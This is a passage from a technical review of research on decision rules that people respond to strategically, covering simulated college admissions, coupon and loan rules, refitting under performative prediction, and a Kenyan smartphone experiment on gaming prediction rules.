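3. It tosses another coin to add or subtract a small number of points from the applicant's final score, 0.2 in the simulations, and announces this in advance too. Adding points has the same effect as lowering the threshold for that applicant.
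4. Applicants respond, the college fills its places, and it records the outcomes.
5. A regression of outcomes on the changes in weights estimates the direct effect.
6. A regression of outcomes on the changes in points estimates what a higher threshold does to the average outcome.
7. Regressions of who passes on both kinds of change, together with the share of applicants near the threshold, show how far the threshold would move if the new weights applied to everyone.

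The college then adds the two effects, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that improves outcomes, and starts again. It doesn't need to know any applicant's costs or raw covariates.

The method needs a great many applicants. Sahoo and Wager simulate a million in each of 50 rounds. If the outcome has a standard deviation of about 9 months, as in their simulation, the estimated direct effect of each weight has a standard error of 0.36 months per unit of weight. With 10,000 applicants per round, the standard error would be 3.6 months, while the best and worst rules in the simulation differ by less than 2 months in total. Larger changes to the weights would reduce the error but disturb the equilibrium more. The method also assumes that applicants will notice that a weight is 0.325 instead of 0.300 and prepare differently. A college has one admissions round a year, so 50 rounds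 would take at least 50 years, which makes the method better suited to online platforms than to colleges.

### The college-admissions simulation

To test the method, Sahoo and Wager built a population from the records of 14,915 students in the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed a nationally representative sample of US students from eighth grade onwards. Each record has nine covariates from the final year of school: test scores in reading, maths, science and history, and average grades in English, maths, science, social studies and a foreign language. It also includes a measure of family background and the number of months the student spent in college or other further education between June 1992 and August 1994.

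The study doesn't record how hard it was for students to change their scores, so Sahoo and Wager assume how much effort it takes. Raising a test score takes little effort, and the same amount for every student, with a coefficient of 0.1. Raising a grade takes more, in inverse proportion to the student's percentile in family background. A student at the 80th percentile therefore needs a quarter of the effort that a student at the 20th needs to raise a grade by the same amount.

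Sahoo and Wager then infer each student's raw covariates by treating the recorded scores as the student's best response to a college that gives all nine covariates the same weight. Computing responses for thousands of students would take too long, so they group the students into eight types and draw every simulated applicant from these. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.20, which is high enough to guarantee a single equilibrium threshold but not to guarantee convergence to it.

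The college accepts 30 per cent of applicants. Sahoo and Wager give it three aims in turn. The first is for students to stay enrolled for as many months as possible, and the second is to admit students with high raw test scores. For the third, the outcome is the inverse of family background, so the college does best by admitting poorer students. Rejected applicants count as zero under all three aims, so the average over all applicants is 30 per cent of the average among those admitted.

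The simulation compares three methods. The trial-learned rule comes from a simulated trial with a million students, in which a regression estimates the effect of admission from the nine covariates. The other two use the small random changes. One follows only the direct effect of the weights, while the other also follows their effect through the threshold. The table gives each method's average outcome at equilibrium and the spread over ten runs.

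| Outcome | Correlation with family background | Trial-learned rule | Direct effect only | Both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled | 0.44 | 4.02 ± 0.06 | 5.10 ± 0.14 | 5.95 ± 0.21 |
| Raw test scores | 0.07 | 2.68 ± 0.21 | 2.65 ± 0.01 | 2.77 ± 0.01 |
| Inverse of family background | −0.82 | 1.63 ± 0.02 | 1.71 ± 0.01 | 2.71 ± 0.01 |

Students admitted by the method that accounts for both effects stay enrolled for an average of 19.8 months, 48 per cent longer than the 13.4 months under the trial-learned rule. The average under the method that ignores the threshold is 17.0 months.

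### How family background shapes the results

Students from richer families tend to stay enrolled longer, so the ability to raise grades predicts a better result on the first outcome. In the run whose weights Sahoo and Wager report, the best rule gives English grades a weight of 0.57 and social studies grades a weight of 0.62, and it mainly admits richer students.

Raw test scores are almost unrelated to family background in the simulated data, so the college learns little from applicants' ability to raise their grades. The best rule relies mostly on the tests in reading, maths and science. It gives negative weights to three of the five grades and admits students from varied backgrounds.

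When the college wants poorer students, the best rule gives the tests almost no weight and every grade a negative weight, between −0.30 and −0.55. In the model, lowering a grade is as hard as raising it by the same amount, so few students find it worthwhile to do much worse. Such a rule could hardly work in practice, because real students could lower their grades by leaving questions blank, and richer students could do this as easily as anyone else.

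The method that ignores the threshold does badly on this third outcome, probably because each admitted student adds something to the total. The direct effect is calculated with the threshold fixed, so almost any change that brings more applicants above it then looks like an improvement. In the reported run, the weights are all positive for all three outcomes, which fits this explanation. For the third outcome, positive weights on grades bring in the richer students, whom the college values least. Once the method accounts for the places these students take, the weights on grades turn negative and the average outcome rises from 1.71 to 2.71.

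Ignoring the threshold doesn't always matter this much. In Sahoo and Wager's simulation of naturals and gamers with ten covariates, the trial-learned rule achieves 5.83, the method that ignores the threshold 6.12, and the full method 6.15.

### Assumed costs and eight types

The simulation shows that the full method can find better weights without the college knowing applicants' costs, when applicants behave as modelled. It can't show how much real colleges lose, because the size of the differences depends on costs Sahoo and Wager chose.

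The assumption that tests are equally easy for everyone looks doubtful even in the students' own data. Buchmann, Condron and Roscigno, in *Shadow Education, American Style*, use the same 1988 study and find notable class differences in preparation for the SAT, the US admissions test, especially in expensive courses and private tutoring, with at least moderate consequences for scores. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, model both preparing for a test and retaking it as easier for wealthier students. If a college combines an applicant's best section scores from different attempts, those who can afford a retake also get more chances to be lucky. In Sahoo and Wager's model, each applicant gets a single draw of luck. If test scores, like grades, were easier for some groups to raise, the college would lose its only set of covariates that every group can raise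 equally easily, which matters most for the second outcome.

Some of the data are also questionable. Sahoo and Wager fill in missing test scores with values of about 64, on scales that run from the high twenties to about 70. This makes students with missing scores look like strong applicants, and may be one reason test scores have a correlation of only 0.07 with family background.

On the second outcome, the trial-learned rule does about as well as the method that follows only the direct effect (2.68 against 2.65). The full method beats the trial-learned rule by 0.09, which is less than that rule's spread of 0.21 between runs. Sahoo and Wager report statistical tests only for the comparison between the two methods that use small random changes. In that comparison, the full method is clearly better on all three outcomes.

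Even where the trial-learned rule does much worse, strategic response may not be the only reason. For months enrolled, the rule's largest weight is −0.67, on maths grades, so it heavily penalises applicants with high maths grades. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation because the trial has a million students. A more likely explanation is that the regression fits a linear formula with nine covariates to only eight types of student. Many different formulas can fit so few types about equally well, and the fitted one may rank them badly. A more flexible model, or a population with more types, might have produced a better rule from the same kind of trial.

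The trial value would help to separate these explanations, but Sahoo and Wager report only how each rule performs after students respond. If the trial-learned rule would have achieved nearly 6 months without any response, the fall to 4.02 is a deployment gap. If it would have achieved only 4.5, most of its shortfall comes from the regression. They also don't report how a lottery would perform. They fill in missing enrolment figures with 19.2 months. If that is close to the average for all students, a lottery would yield about 5.8 months per applicant, more than the trial-learned rule and almost as much as the best one.

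## Simulation: learning a better rule by changing it and observing the response

Nobody responds to a rule in an ordinary trial, so planners who will face very different responses can collect identical data. Suppose three shops offer the coupon from the earlier example to the same mix of sure and reluctant buyers. The shops differ only in how much waiting costs sure buyers, which ranges up to $5 in the first shop, $10 in the second and $40 in the third. All three get the same trial results and predict a profit of $6.875 per customer from giving a coupon to everyone who leaves an item in the cart. But the most profitable probability of giving a coupon is 37.5 per cent in the first shop, 75 per cent in the second and 100 per cent in the third. As Munro points out, the trial therefore can't show whether the best rule is all-or-nothing.

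Deploying one rule isn't enough to find the best one either. Suppose a shop gives a coupon to everyone who leaves an item, and half of its sure buyers start to wait. If their waiting costs are spread evenly from $0 to $5, the best coupon probability is 75 per cent. If their costs all lie between $4 and $5, a probability of 80 per cent is enough to stop all of them from waiting, and profit rises from $5.625 to $6.50. If their costs are all below $1, a modest cut in the probability deters nobody, and the shop should keep giving the coupon to everyone who leaves an item. The shop can distinguish these cases only by trying other probabilities.

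### Munro's sequential experiment

Munro proposes an experiment that varies the rule from one period to the next:

1. The planner announces a rule that applies to everyone who arrives in that period.
2. People respond, the planner treats them according to the rule, and the planner calculates their average outcome.
3. The planner updates an estimate of the value of every possible rule. The estimate is a Gaussian process, which gives each rule a best guess and a standard deviation. It treats similar rules as likely to have similar values, so a result at one coupon probability also improves the guesses for nearby ones.
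4. The planner adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each best guess, which gives an upper confidence bound, and announces the rule with the highest bound for the next period.

Suppose a shop's best guess is $5.66 for a coupon probability of 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 cents, and $5.64 for 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 cents. Adding twice the standard deviation to each guess gives upper bounds of $5.70 and $5.76. The shop tries 80 per cent next, even though its best guess for that rule is lower, because it has more to learn about it. As results accumulate, the standard deviations shrink and the shop increasingly chooses the rules that have done well.

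The planner doesn't need a model of people's costs. The method also works for improvement, because it relies on the outcomes each rule produces.

Munro simulates the experiment in a population modelled on an online survey in which some respondents could earn a bonus for solving a maths problem. The simulated planner sees who solves the problem. Treatment is worth 5 for people who like maths and −6 for people who don't. The best rule treats 66 per cent of those who solve the problem and nobody else. The simulation lasts 500 periods, with 2,000 people arriving in each, and Munro runs it 50 times. Average regret, which is the shortfall from the best rule averaged over all periods so far, falls rapidly towards zero.

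Much of that fall in regret could happen without the planner learning to randomise. By Munro's rounded estimates, the best rule is worth about 0.12 per person. Treating everyone who answers correctly, the rule a planner would choose from trial results, is worth about 0.10, while treating the whole population loses 0.94. Most of the regret therefore disappears once the planner stops treating people who answer incorrectly. It is much harder to learn whether to treat 66 per cent or 100 per cent of those who answer correctly, because one period's average outcome has a standard error of about 0.07, roughly three times the difference between the two rules. Munro doesn't report how often the search settled near 66 per cent.

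The method guarantees that total regret grows more slowly than the number of periods, so average regret tends to zero. For the kind of Gaussian process in the simulation, this requires the value to be a very smooth function of the treatment probabilities, with derivatives of every order, but not a concave one. The coupon example isn't strictly smooth enough, because sure buyers start to wait only when leaving an item improves their chance of a coupon, and the curvature of profit changes abruptly at that point. This probably matters little in practice, but a jump in profit would be more serious. If customers ignored the coupon until its probability passed one half, results from just below one half would be a poor guide to what happens just above it.

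### Refitting the rule on new data

A more common practice is refitting, in which the planner deploys a rule, collects data from people responding to it, estimates the effects again and deploys whatever rule now looks best. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this practice for predictions that influence the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely.

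A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its use, so refitting it to those data leaves it unchanged. The best model, which may be a different one, has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that would result from its own use.

Their biased-coin example can be applied to a lender with high-risk and low-risk borrowers. The lender forecasts a default rate of 50 per cent plus θ points for high-risk borrowers and 50 per cent minus θ points for low-risk ones. More extreme forecasts partly fulfil themselves, so the true rates are 50 per cent plus or minus (20 + 0.2θ) points. If the lender starts at θ = 20, the true rates are 24 points from 50 per cent. It refits to θ = 24, which moves them to 24.8 points away, and with further refitting θ soon settles at 25. The lender then forecasts that 75 per cent of high-risk borrowers will default, and 75 per cent do.

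That forecast is stable, but it doesn't have the smallest error. At θ = 33.3 the lender forecasts default risks of 83 and 77 per cent, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. Exaggerating the risk makes defaults more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds that predictions optimised in this way are generally biased, and describes the bias as probably undesirable. A planner who maximises people's outcomes instead of predictive accuracy doesn't have this reason to exaggerate, but the stable rule can still differ from the best one. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the re-estimated weight of 0.68 was stable, but the best weight was 0.59.

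Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually with the data, every stable model is also close to every best one. Without strong convexity, refitting can alternate for ever between two models, however weakly the data respond.

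These results offer little reassurance about treatment rules, because if covariates stay fixed, a rule's value is a straight-line function of each treatment probability, with no curvature. A planner who refits the rule therefore sets each probability to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the latest CATE. To estimate that CATE, the planner also has to make a few random exceptions to the rule. Otherwise everyone with the same covariates gets the same treatment, and there is nobody to compare them with.

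The table shows what refitting does in the three coupon shops, ignoring the small influence of such exceptions.

| Highest waiting cost | Effect among customers who leave items, once the coupon is certain | What refitting does | Profit with refitting | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$0.63 | Alternates between coupons and no coupons | $4.69 on average | $5.35 |
| $10 | +$0.83 | Keeps the certain coupon | $5.63 | $5.70 |
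| $40 | +$2.78 | Keeps the certain coupon | $6.56 | $6.56 |

In the $10 shop, the effect stays positive, so refitting produces the same rule and the shop never tries the lottery that would earn more. Even if the shop started with that lottery, its first refit would make the coupon certain.

The $5 shop does worse than if it had never offered coupons. When the coupon is certain, every sure buyer waits for it, so the effect turns negative and the shop withdraws the offer. The sure buyers then check out at once again, which makes the coupon look profitable again. Adjusting the probability gradually would stop this cycle, but the shop would settle at 75 per cent, twice the best probability. At 75 per cent, the average effect of a coupon is zero and profit is $5.00, the same as with no coupons.

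Refitting fails in these cases because it uses the direct term in the condition for the best rule but leaves out the strategic term. It does no harm in the $40 shop or the upgrade example, where the learned rule was already the best.

Much of the research on learning from people's responses has nevertheless aimed at stable rules. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers planners who make sequences of decisions, describes all earlier work in that area as using repeated retraining to reach stable policies that fall short of the best policy. The paper looks for an algorithm that reaches the best policy.

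### Learning more from each round

Munro's search has to learn a separate treatment probability for every combination of covariates. Ten yes-or-no covariates give 1,024 combinations, and each period supplies only one average outcome. Chen and colleagues argue that the search can't be scaled beyond a single covariate.

The proposed method separates one covariate that people can change, with perhaps 5 to 20 levels, from the many that they can't. A loan applicant might be able to raise their credit score but not change their age or employment history. Given the rest of their record, this applicant cares only about the chance of a loan at each score level. With five levels, those chances might be 10, 30, 60, 80 and 90 per cent. Applicants with other records face different sets of chances, so one round with 3,000 people can show how people respond to thousands of sets.

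The planner uses this variation as follows:

1. For a number of warm-up rounds, the planner adjusts the rule gradually, using estimated treatment effects and ignoring people's responses. This is a gentle form of refitting.
2. The planner trains a neural network on the warm-up data to predict, from the list a person faces, which level that person will show.
3. In later rounds, the planner keeps adjusting the rule, but now also takes into account how each adjustment would change the levels that people show.

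The neural network replaces assumptions about what people want and how hard it is for them to respond. But the method still assumes that a person's fixed record affects their response only through the list. This assumption fails if two applicants face the same list but the richer one can raise a score more easily. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the lists further to handle such cases.

The first test of the method uses an invented population with one changeable covariate and 20 fixed ones, in 100 rounds of 3,000 people. The second uses 307,508 real loan records with 55 fixed covariates, divided into 300 rounds. Both tests simulate people's responses, and moving up one level reduces a person's payoff by a tenth of what treatment is worth to them.

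| Rule | Invented population | Loan records (average revenue, in units of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive estimated CATE, learned while everyone had the same chance of treatment | – | 1.29 |
| Positive CATE, using the true effects | 2.92 | 1.74 |
| Gradual refitting | 2.89 | 2.35 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 5.23 | 3.51 |

The rule that earns 1.29 is the closest to a trial-learned rule, and the new method earns nearly three times as much. Some of that difference comes from errors in estimating the effects, since the same kind of rule earns 1.74 when the planner knows the true effects. Refitting earned more than either version of that rule on the loan records, but it peaked at 2.61 and then fell to 2.35 as it continued.

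These gains are far larger than the 8 cents from the coupon lottery because the simulated responses are improvements. In the invented population, each level adds 2.5 to the effect of treatment. Someone with an effect of +1 is treated under the positive-CATE rule and has no reason to move up a level. If the rule required two more levels, that person would give up a fifth of the value of treatment to reach them, and the effect would rise to +6. The new method finds rules that lead people to move up like this. Under it, 74 per cent of the invented population changed level, compared with 37.5 per cent under the positive-CATE rule.

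The loan simulation also makes improvement very valuable. Moving up one score level raises an applicant's chance of repaying by 6 percentage points. A default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so each level adds 30 per cent of the loan amount to expected revenue. If applicants could raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the bank would lose this gain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing covariates into changeable and fixed ones would be questionable for gaming, where applicants may be able to fake many parts of a record.

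The method still performs well when the simulated applicants misjudge their chances or respond partly at random, and when the planner groups 50 true levels into 10. Its advantage over refitting shrinks as responding becomes harder. When the burden of changing by one level equals a fifth of the value of treatment, the method earns 3.08 on the loan records against 2.26 for refitting. At three tenths, it earns little more than refitting. The theoretical guarantee requires the rule's value to be concave, which Chen and colleagues concede is generally not the case. They also don't compare their method directly with methods like Munro's, because they consider those too inefficient.

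### Time, harm and people who look ahead

Munro's 500 periods would take almost ten years at one rule a week. A shop could change its coupon rule daily, but each change requires engineering work, and customers need time to notice it. Outcomes measured too early still reflect responses to the previous rule. This is partly why Munro gives everyone the same rule within a period. Customers can then learn about it from one another, which would be much harder if each faced a different rule, as in Sahoo and Wager's experiment.

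If a shop tries one rule at a time, a rule it tries in December may look good only because of Christmas. Munro suggests giving different rules to separate groups at the same time, provided that people learn about their own group's rule but not about other groups' rules. A retailer might use different cities as the groups.

Detecting a small difference between rules also takes many people. In the coupon example, a shop would need about 15,000 customers under each of two rules before the lottery's 8-cent advantage was twice its standard error. For predictions, *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) derives limits on a model's error that depend on the sample size and on the share of the sample who changed their behaviour because of the predictions.

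Outcomes can also be slow to arrive. A shop knows within days whether a coupon led to a sale, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Chen and colleagues' approach helps here because the neural network learns from the covariates people show, which the bank sees at once. The bank still needs outcomes to estimate the effects, but those from earlier rounds remain informative after the rule changes if a higher score reflects a real improvement, as Chen and colleagues assume. If applicants are gaming the score instead, the old estimates go out of date as the mix of applicants at each score changes.

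A planner who knows the general form of the response can find a better rule with far fewer changes. One simulation in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* deploys extreme predictions for only four steps, estimates the strength of the response from the results, and then uses the best predictions under that estimate. Bong likewise infers people's reach from their responses to a single rule. But a planner who assumes the wrong form can end up with a worse rule. Suppose the coupon shop sees half its sure buyers waiting, assumes that waiting costs are evenly spread, and lowers the coupon probability to 75 per cent. If the costs of those who wait are all below $1, they will keep waiting, and profit will fall from $5.63 to $5.47.

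People who arrive during a search are also subject to the bad rules it tries. An upper confidence bound favours rules the planner knows little about, and some of these will be harmful. In Munro's simulation, treating the whole population for one period loses as much as using the trial-learned rule instead of the best one for about 45 periods. A planner with trial data could avoid most of this loss by starting from the trial-learned rule and trying only rules close to it, at the risk of missing a better one further away. Such a search may be acceptable for coupons, but a clinic would have to justify giving some patients a treatment that its trial had found harmful for people like them.

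Munro also assumes that people respond only to the current rule and don't try to influence later ones. Chen and colleagues have new people arrive in every round, so nobody in their simulations has a reason to look ahead, but regular customers of the coupon shop might. If sure buyers stopped waiting while the shop was testing generous coupons, those coupons would look more profitable than they are. The shop might then adopt them permanently, and the sure buyers could start waiting again. One customer can barely affect the test, since a single sure buyer who declines a coupon changes the average profit among 2,000 customers by a quarter of a cent. The risk is greater when a few large customers account for much of the business, or when consultants advise many applicants at once.

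## Controlled experiments: people who are told what the rule rewards

In all of these simulations, people respond to the rule according to formulas that the researchers chose. Two experiments measured what real people do when told what a rule rewards. Munro ran a short online survey, and Björkegren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with smartphone users in Kenya. Neither experiment measured a treatment effect, so both are better evidence of how people respond than of how much worse a treatment rule performs as a result.

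### A dollar for solving an equation

Munro imagines a planner who wants to give free calculators to people who like maths. Everyone would accept a calculator, if only to sell it. The planner can't see who likes maths but can see who solves a maths problem.

To find out how people respond to such a rule, Munro surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first rated how much they liked maths from 1 to 5, and Munro counted a 4 or 5 as liking it. At the end, they could give either solution of 2x² − 5x = 3 or skip the question. In the first wave, people earned 10 cents for the survey whatever they answered. In the second wave, a correct solution also earned a $1 bonus, which stood in for the calculator. Munro analysed the first 316 respondents in each wave.

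| | No bonus | $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Share who like maths | 43% | 49% |
| Correct answers, everyone | 41% | 60% |
| Correct answers, people who like maths | 56% | 72% |
| Correct answers, people who don't | 29% | 48% |

These figures come from the 2023 version of the paper. In the 2022 version, Munro gives 71 per cent instead of 72 and 59 instead of 60.

The bonus raised the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points among people who don't like maths and by 16 among people who do. Each rise is at least about three times its standard error. The 3-point difference between them has a standard error of about 7.6, so the survey doesn't show that either group responds more strongly. But even if both groups respond equally, the bonus makes a correct answer weaker evidence that someone likes maths. People who like maths were 1.9 times as likely as the others to answer correctly without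 the bonus, and 1.5 times as likely with it.

Nobody received a calculator, so the survey has no outcome data. Munro instead assigned the same treatment effects as in the simulated search for a better rule, +5 for people who like maths and −6 for everyone else. With these assumed effects, the average effect among people who answer correctly falls from 0.566 in the first wave to 0.495 in the second.

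That small fall is misleading, because the share of people who like maths happened to be 6 percentage points higher in the second wave. That difference is about what chance could produce, and it has nothing to do with the bonus, which didn't depend on the answer to the first question. If the share is held at 46 per cent in both waves, the average of the two, the average effect among people who answer correctly falls from 0.84 to 0.17. This fall is about 1.5 times its standard error, so there is still some doubt that the effect fell at all.

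The same calculation gives the deployment gap for a rule that gives a calculator to everyone who answers correctly. If outcomes without a calculator count as zero, the rule is worth 0.35 per person in the trial and 0.10 per person in deployment, so the gap is −0.25.

The size and sign of that gap depend on the effects that Munro assigned. If a calculator harmed people who don't like maths by only 3 units instead of 6, the gap would be +0.06, because the extra people who like maths would gain more than the others lost. The gap changes sign at about 3.6 units of harm. The survey measured the mix of people who respond to a $1 bonus, but a planner would still need a trial to learn how the treatment affects them.

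The survey also tested only one bonus, and no respondent faced a 66 per cent chance of a bonus, the best probability in the simulated search. To fit the simulated population to the survey, Munro assumes that people's costs of solving the problem are evenly spread up to a maximum. Munro estimates that maximum at $4.13 (standard error $1.83) for people who don't like maths and $3.30 (standard error $2.30) for people who do. Data from a single bonus can't show whether costs are evenly spread.

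### Phone records in Kenya

The Kenyan experiment varied the rewards much more. It imitated digital credit, in which lenders decide whether to make small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants installed an app that ran in the background and recorded when they called, texted, charged their phones and used other apps. The researchers calculated more than 1,000 measures of behaviour from these records.

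Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people according to how closely their phone use resembled that of someone with a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The experiment tests prediction rather than treatment effects, because the planner wants each payment to match a fixed characteristic of the person, and nobody measured whether the money helped some people more than others.

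The experiment ran in weekly rounds, with three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data got the same payment, however they used their phones.
2. In weeks with a simple rule, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. It chose the behaviour and the amount at random for each participant. Some amounts were negative, so that each text or call reduced the payment.
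3. In weeks with a full rule, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner", or has some other characteristic. Chance determined which characteristic the app looked for, whether it used a standard rule or one adjusted for people's responses, and whether it disclosed the rule.

When the app disclosed a rule, it gave the formula in words and a calculator with sliders, so participants could see what they would earn by making more calls or sending fewer texts. Because focus groups had struggled with decimals, the app rounded the weights and used phrases such as "minus 1 Ksh. for every 10 texts you send", according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the paper. Participants decided whether to take part each week before they saw their rule,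 so the rule couldn't influence that decision.

### Which behaviours were cheap to change

The simple rules show how much each behaviour changes when people are paid for it. Raising the payment by one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while raising it by one cent per person called during working hours increased the number of people called by only 0.5.

Some payments also changed behaviours they weren't meant to affect. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to call them.

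Björkegren and colleagues predict the response to untried rules by assuming that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person c·d²/2. Under this assumption, a person who earns β cents per unit changes the behaviour by β/c units. The table gives the estimated c for several behaviours and the response it implies.

| Behaviour, per week | Estimated c | Change if each unit pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
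| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

Most of the pattern is unsurprising, because texts cost less than calls and people control the calls they make better than the calls they receive. Measures that predicted income or intelligence equally well could differ enormously in how easy they were to change. Average battery level, for example, was one of the best predictors and also very easy to manipulate.

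Participants differed in their ability to game the rules. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also showed larger differences between people. Rewarding these behaviours is therefore doubly risky for a planner, because people change them more and because the large differences in response put people in the wrong order.

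The assumed cost curve fits the data only approximately. People responded less than proportionately to larger payments, and less to penalties than to rewards. The weaker response to penalties matters for the income rule, which penalises texts, whereas most of the simple rules rewarded people for doing more of something.

### Building the response into the rule

The standard rule came from a LASSO regression fitted to behaviour in the control weeks. Björkegren and colleagues call the adjusted version "strategy-robust". They constructed it as follows:

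1. Each person's natural behaviour, xᵢₖ for behaviour k, is their average over the control weeks.
2. The responses to the simple rules give the cost cₖ of changing each behaviour, and the spread of gaming ability, γᵢ, around an average of about 1.
3. Under a rule that pays βₖ for each unit of behaviour k, person i should show xᵢₖ + γᵢ · βₖ/cₖ.
4. The planner chooses the fixed amount α and the weights β that make the average of this squared error as small as possible:

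[ yᵢ − α − Σ βₖ · ( xᵢₖ + γᵢ · βₖ/cₖ ) ]²

Here yᵢ is the payment the planner wants to make to person i. An ordinary regression leaves out the term with γᵢ. The method that includes this term averages over many random draws from the estimated distribution of gaming ability, because the planner doesn't know an applicant's ability when the rule is in use. Both methods also include a penalty that limits each rule to three behaviours, to keep it simple enough to explain.

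Responding to the rule raises person i's payment by γᵢ · Σ βₖ²/cₖ, which has the same form as the score rise in Sahoo and Wager's model. The adjustment mostly reduces weights that are large relative to the cost of changing the behaviour, as in the two income rules.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | $3.01 | $3.05 |
| For each call made | +0.63 cents | +0.54 cents |
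| For each text sent | −0.40 cents | −0.11 cents |
| For each text received | +0.07 cents | – |
| For each text sent or received in the evening | – | −0.12 cents |

The adjusted rule keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters.

The incentives are small. Given the estimated costs, a person of average ability who knew the standard rule would send 11 fewer texts a week, make one more call and earn about 5 cents more. Björkegren and colleagues still predicted that disclosure would increase the standard rule's typical error by 10 cents, which can only happen if some people respond far more strongly than average.

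The measured responses to the income rule are imprecise. When the app disclosed the standard rule, participants made 13.7 more calls a week than in control weeks, with a standard error of 7.9, and sent 17.5 fewer texts, with a standard error of 15.7. Both changes were in the direction that raised their payments. When the app told people only that it was looking for high earners, they made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, which would have lowered their payments. Neither of those changes is distinguishable from zero, but they suggest that knowing a rule's aim does little to help people game it.

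### Standard and adjusted rules compared

The table shows the typical error in dollars, which is the root mean squared difference between the payment a rule made and the payment the planner wanted to make. The last two columns average the errors of the income rule and a rule for intelligence, which the researchers measured with a test of visual patterns.

| | Income, standard | Income, adjusted | Both, standard | Both, adjusted |
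|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | 3.574 | 3.583 | 4.273 | 4.278 |
| Predicted after disclosure | 3.672 | 3.585 | 4.328 | 4.279 |
| Actual, rule secret | 3.549 | 3.525 | 4.224 | 4.216 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | 3.675 | 3.484 | 4.356 | 4.189 |

In the control weeks, the standard rule was slightly more accurate, as expected when nobody responds. Once the app disclosed the rules, the adjusted rule was more accurate, by $0.19 (5 per cent) for income and by 4 per cent on average across income and intelligence.

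This is weak evidence for income alone. The comparison uses 90 person-weeks under the standard rule and 74 under the adjusted one, and the rules' errors have standard errors of $0.18 and $0.24. The rules also had little accuracy to lose, because ten measures of phone use together explained under 3 per cent of the variation in income. That implies that paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.62, and the disclosed standard rule apparently did no better.

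The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine all the characteristics they tested. In that analysis, the adjusted rules were 12 per cent more accurate than the standard ones when people were told what the rules rewarded, and the difference was 1 per cent when they were not told.

Disclosure made the standard rules 17 per cent less accurate and the adjusted rules 6 per cent less accurate. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report larger losses of 23 per cent for standard rules and 9.3 per cent for adjusted ones, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. In both versions, adjusting the rule removes more than half of the loss from disclosure. For income and intelligence, disclosure increased the standard rules' error by only 3 per cent and didn't increase the adjusted rules' error, so most of the loss must come from other characteristics.

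Secrecy is a common defence against gaming, but a planner may have to publish the rule where applicants have a legal right to an explanation. The planner can switch to an adjusted rule at the same time. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that going from a secret standard rule to a published adjusted one makes predictions less than 8 per cent worse.

The order of the weeks may have affected the comparison between secret and disclosed rules. Once participants had seen the disclosed rule for a characteristic, the app never gave them a secret rule for the same one, because they could have used what they had learned. Each person's secret weeks for a characteristic therefore came before their disclosed ones. If participants got better at gaming the rules over the months, some of the apparent effect of disclosure would be due to practice.

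Other features of the design probably made gaming milder than it would be under a permanent rule. The challenges changed from week to week, and only 3 per cent of participants' phone communication was with one another, so they had little chance to share tricks. Payments rose steadily with the score, whereas a lender that approves everyone above a cutoff gives some applicants much more to gain from a few extra calls and others nothing.

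### Anticipating gaming without an experiment

Björkegren and colleagues used the estimated costs to simulate two simpler defences on the same participants. One left out the behaviours that are easiest to change. This made the rules harder to game but also removed useful predictors, sometimes so many that simulated accuracy fell. In extreme cases, LASSO selected none of the remaining behaviours.

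The other defence was to disclose and refit the standard rule repeatedly. Its accuracy came close to the adjusted rule's after about four rounds, but then declined. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than before the first refit. This agrees with the theory that refitting can lead away from the best rule, though the responses here came from the estimated model, not from people facing each new rule.

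A planner might also ask people to guess how easy each behaviour is to change. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics, research assistants, staff at the Busara Center and American online workers, how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The difficulty implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty. The respondents greatly underestimated the differences between behaviours. Their answers implied that calls are about 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, but the ratio measured in the experiment was about 14.

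Even such rough guesses can help. In the simulations of disclosed rules in Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix, the error for income is $3.876 with the standard rule, $3.644 with a rule adjusted using the survey's guesses and $3.591 with a rule adjusted using the measured costs. Adjusting with the guesses therefore gives about four fifths of the improvement from using measured costs. For intelligence it gives none, but even using the measured costs reduces the error by only about a cent.

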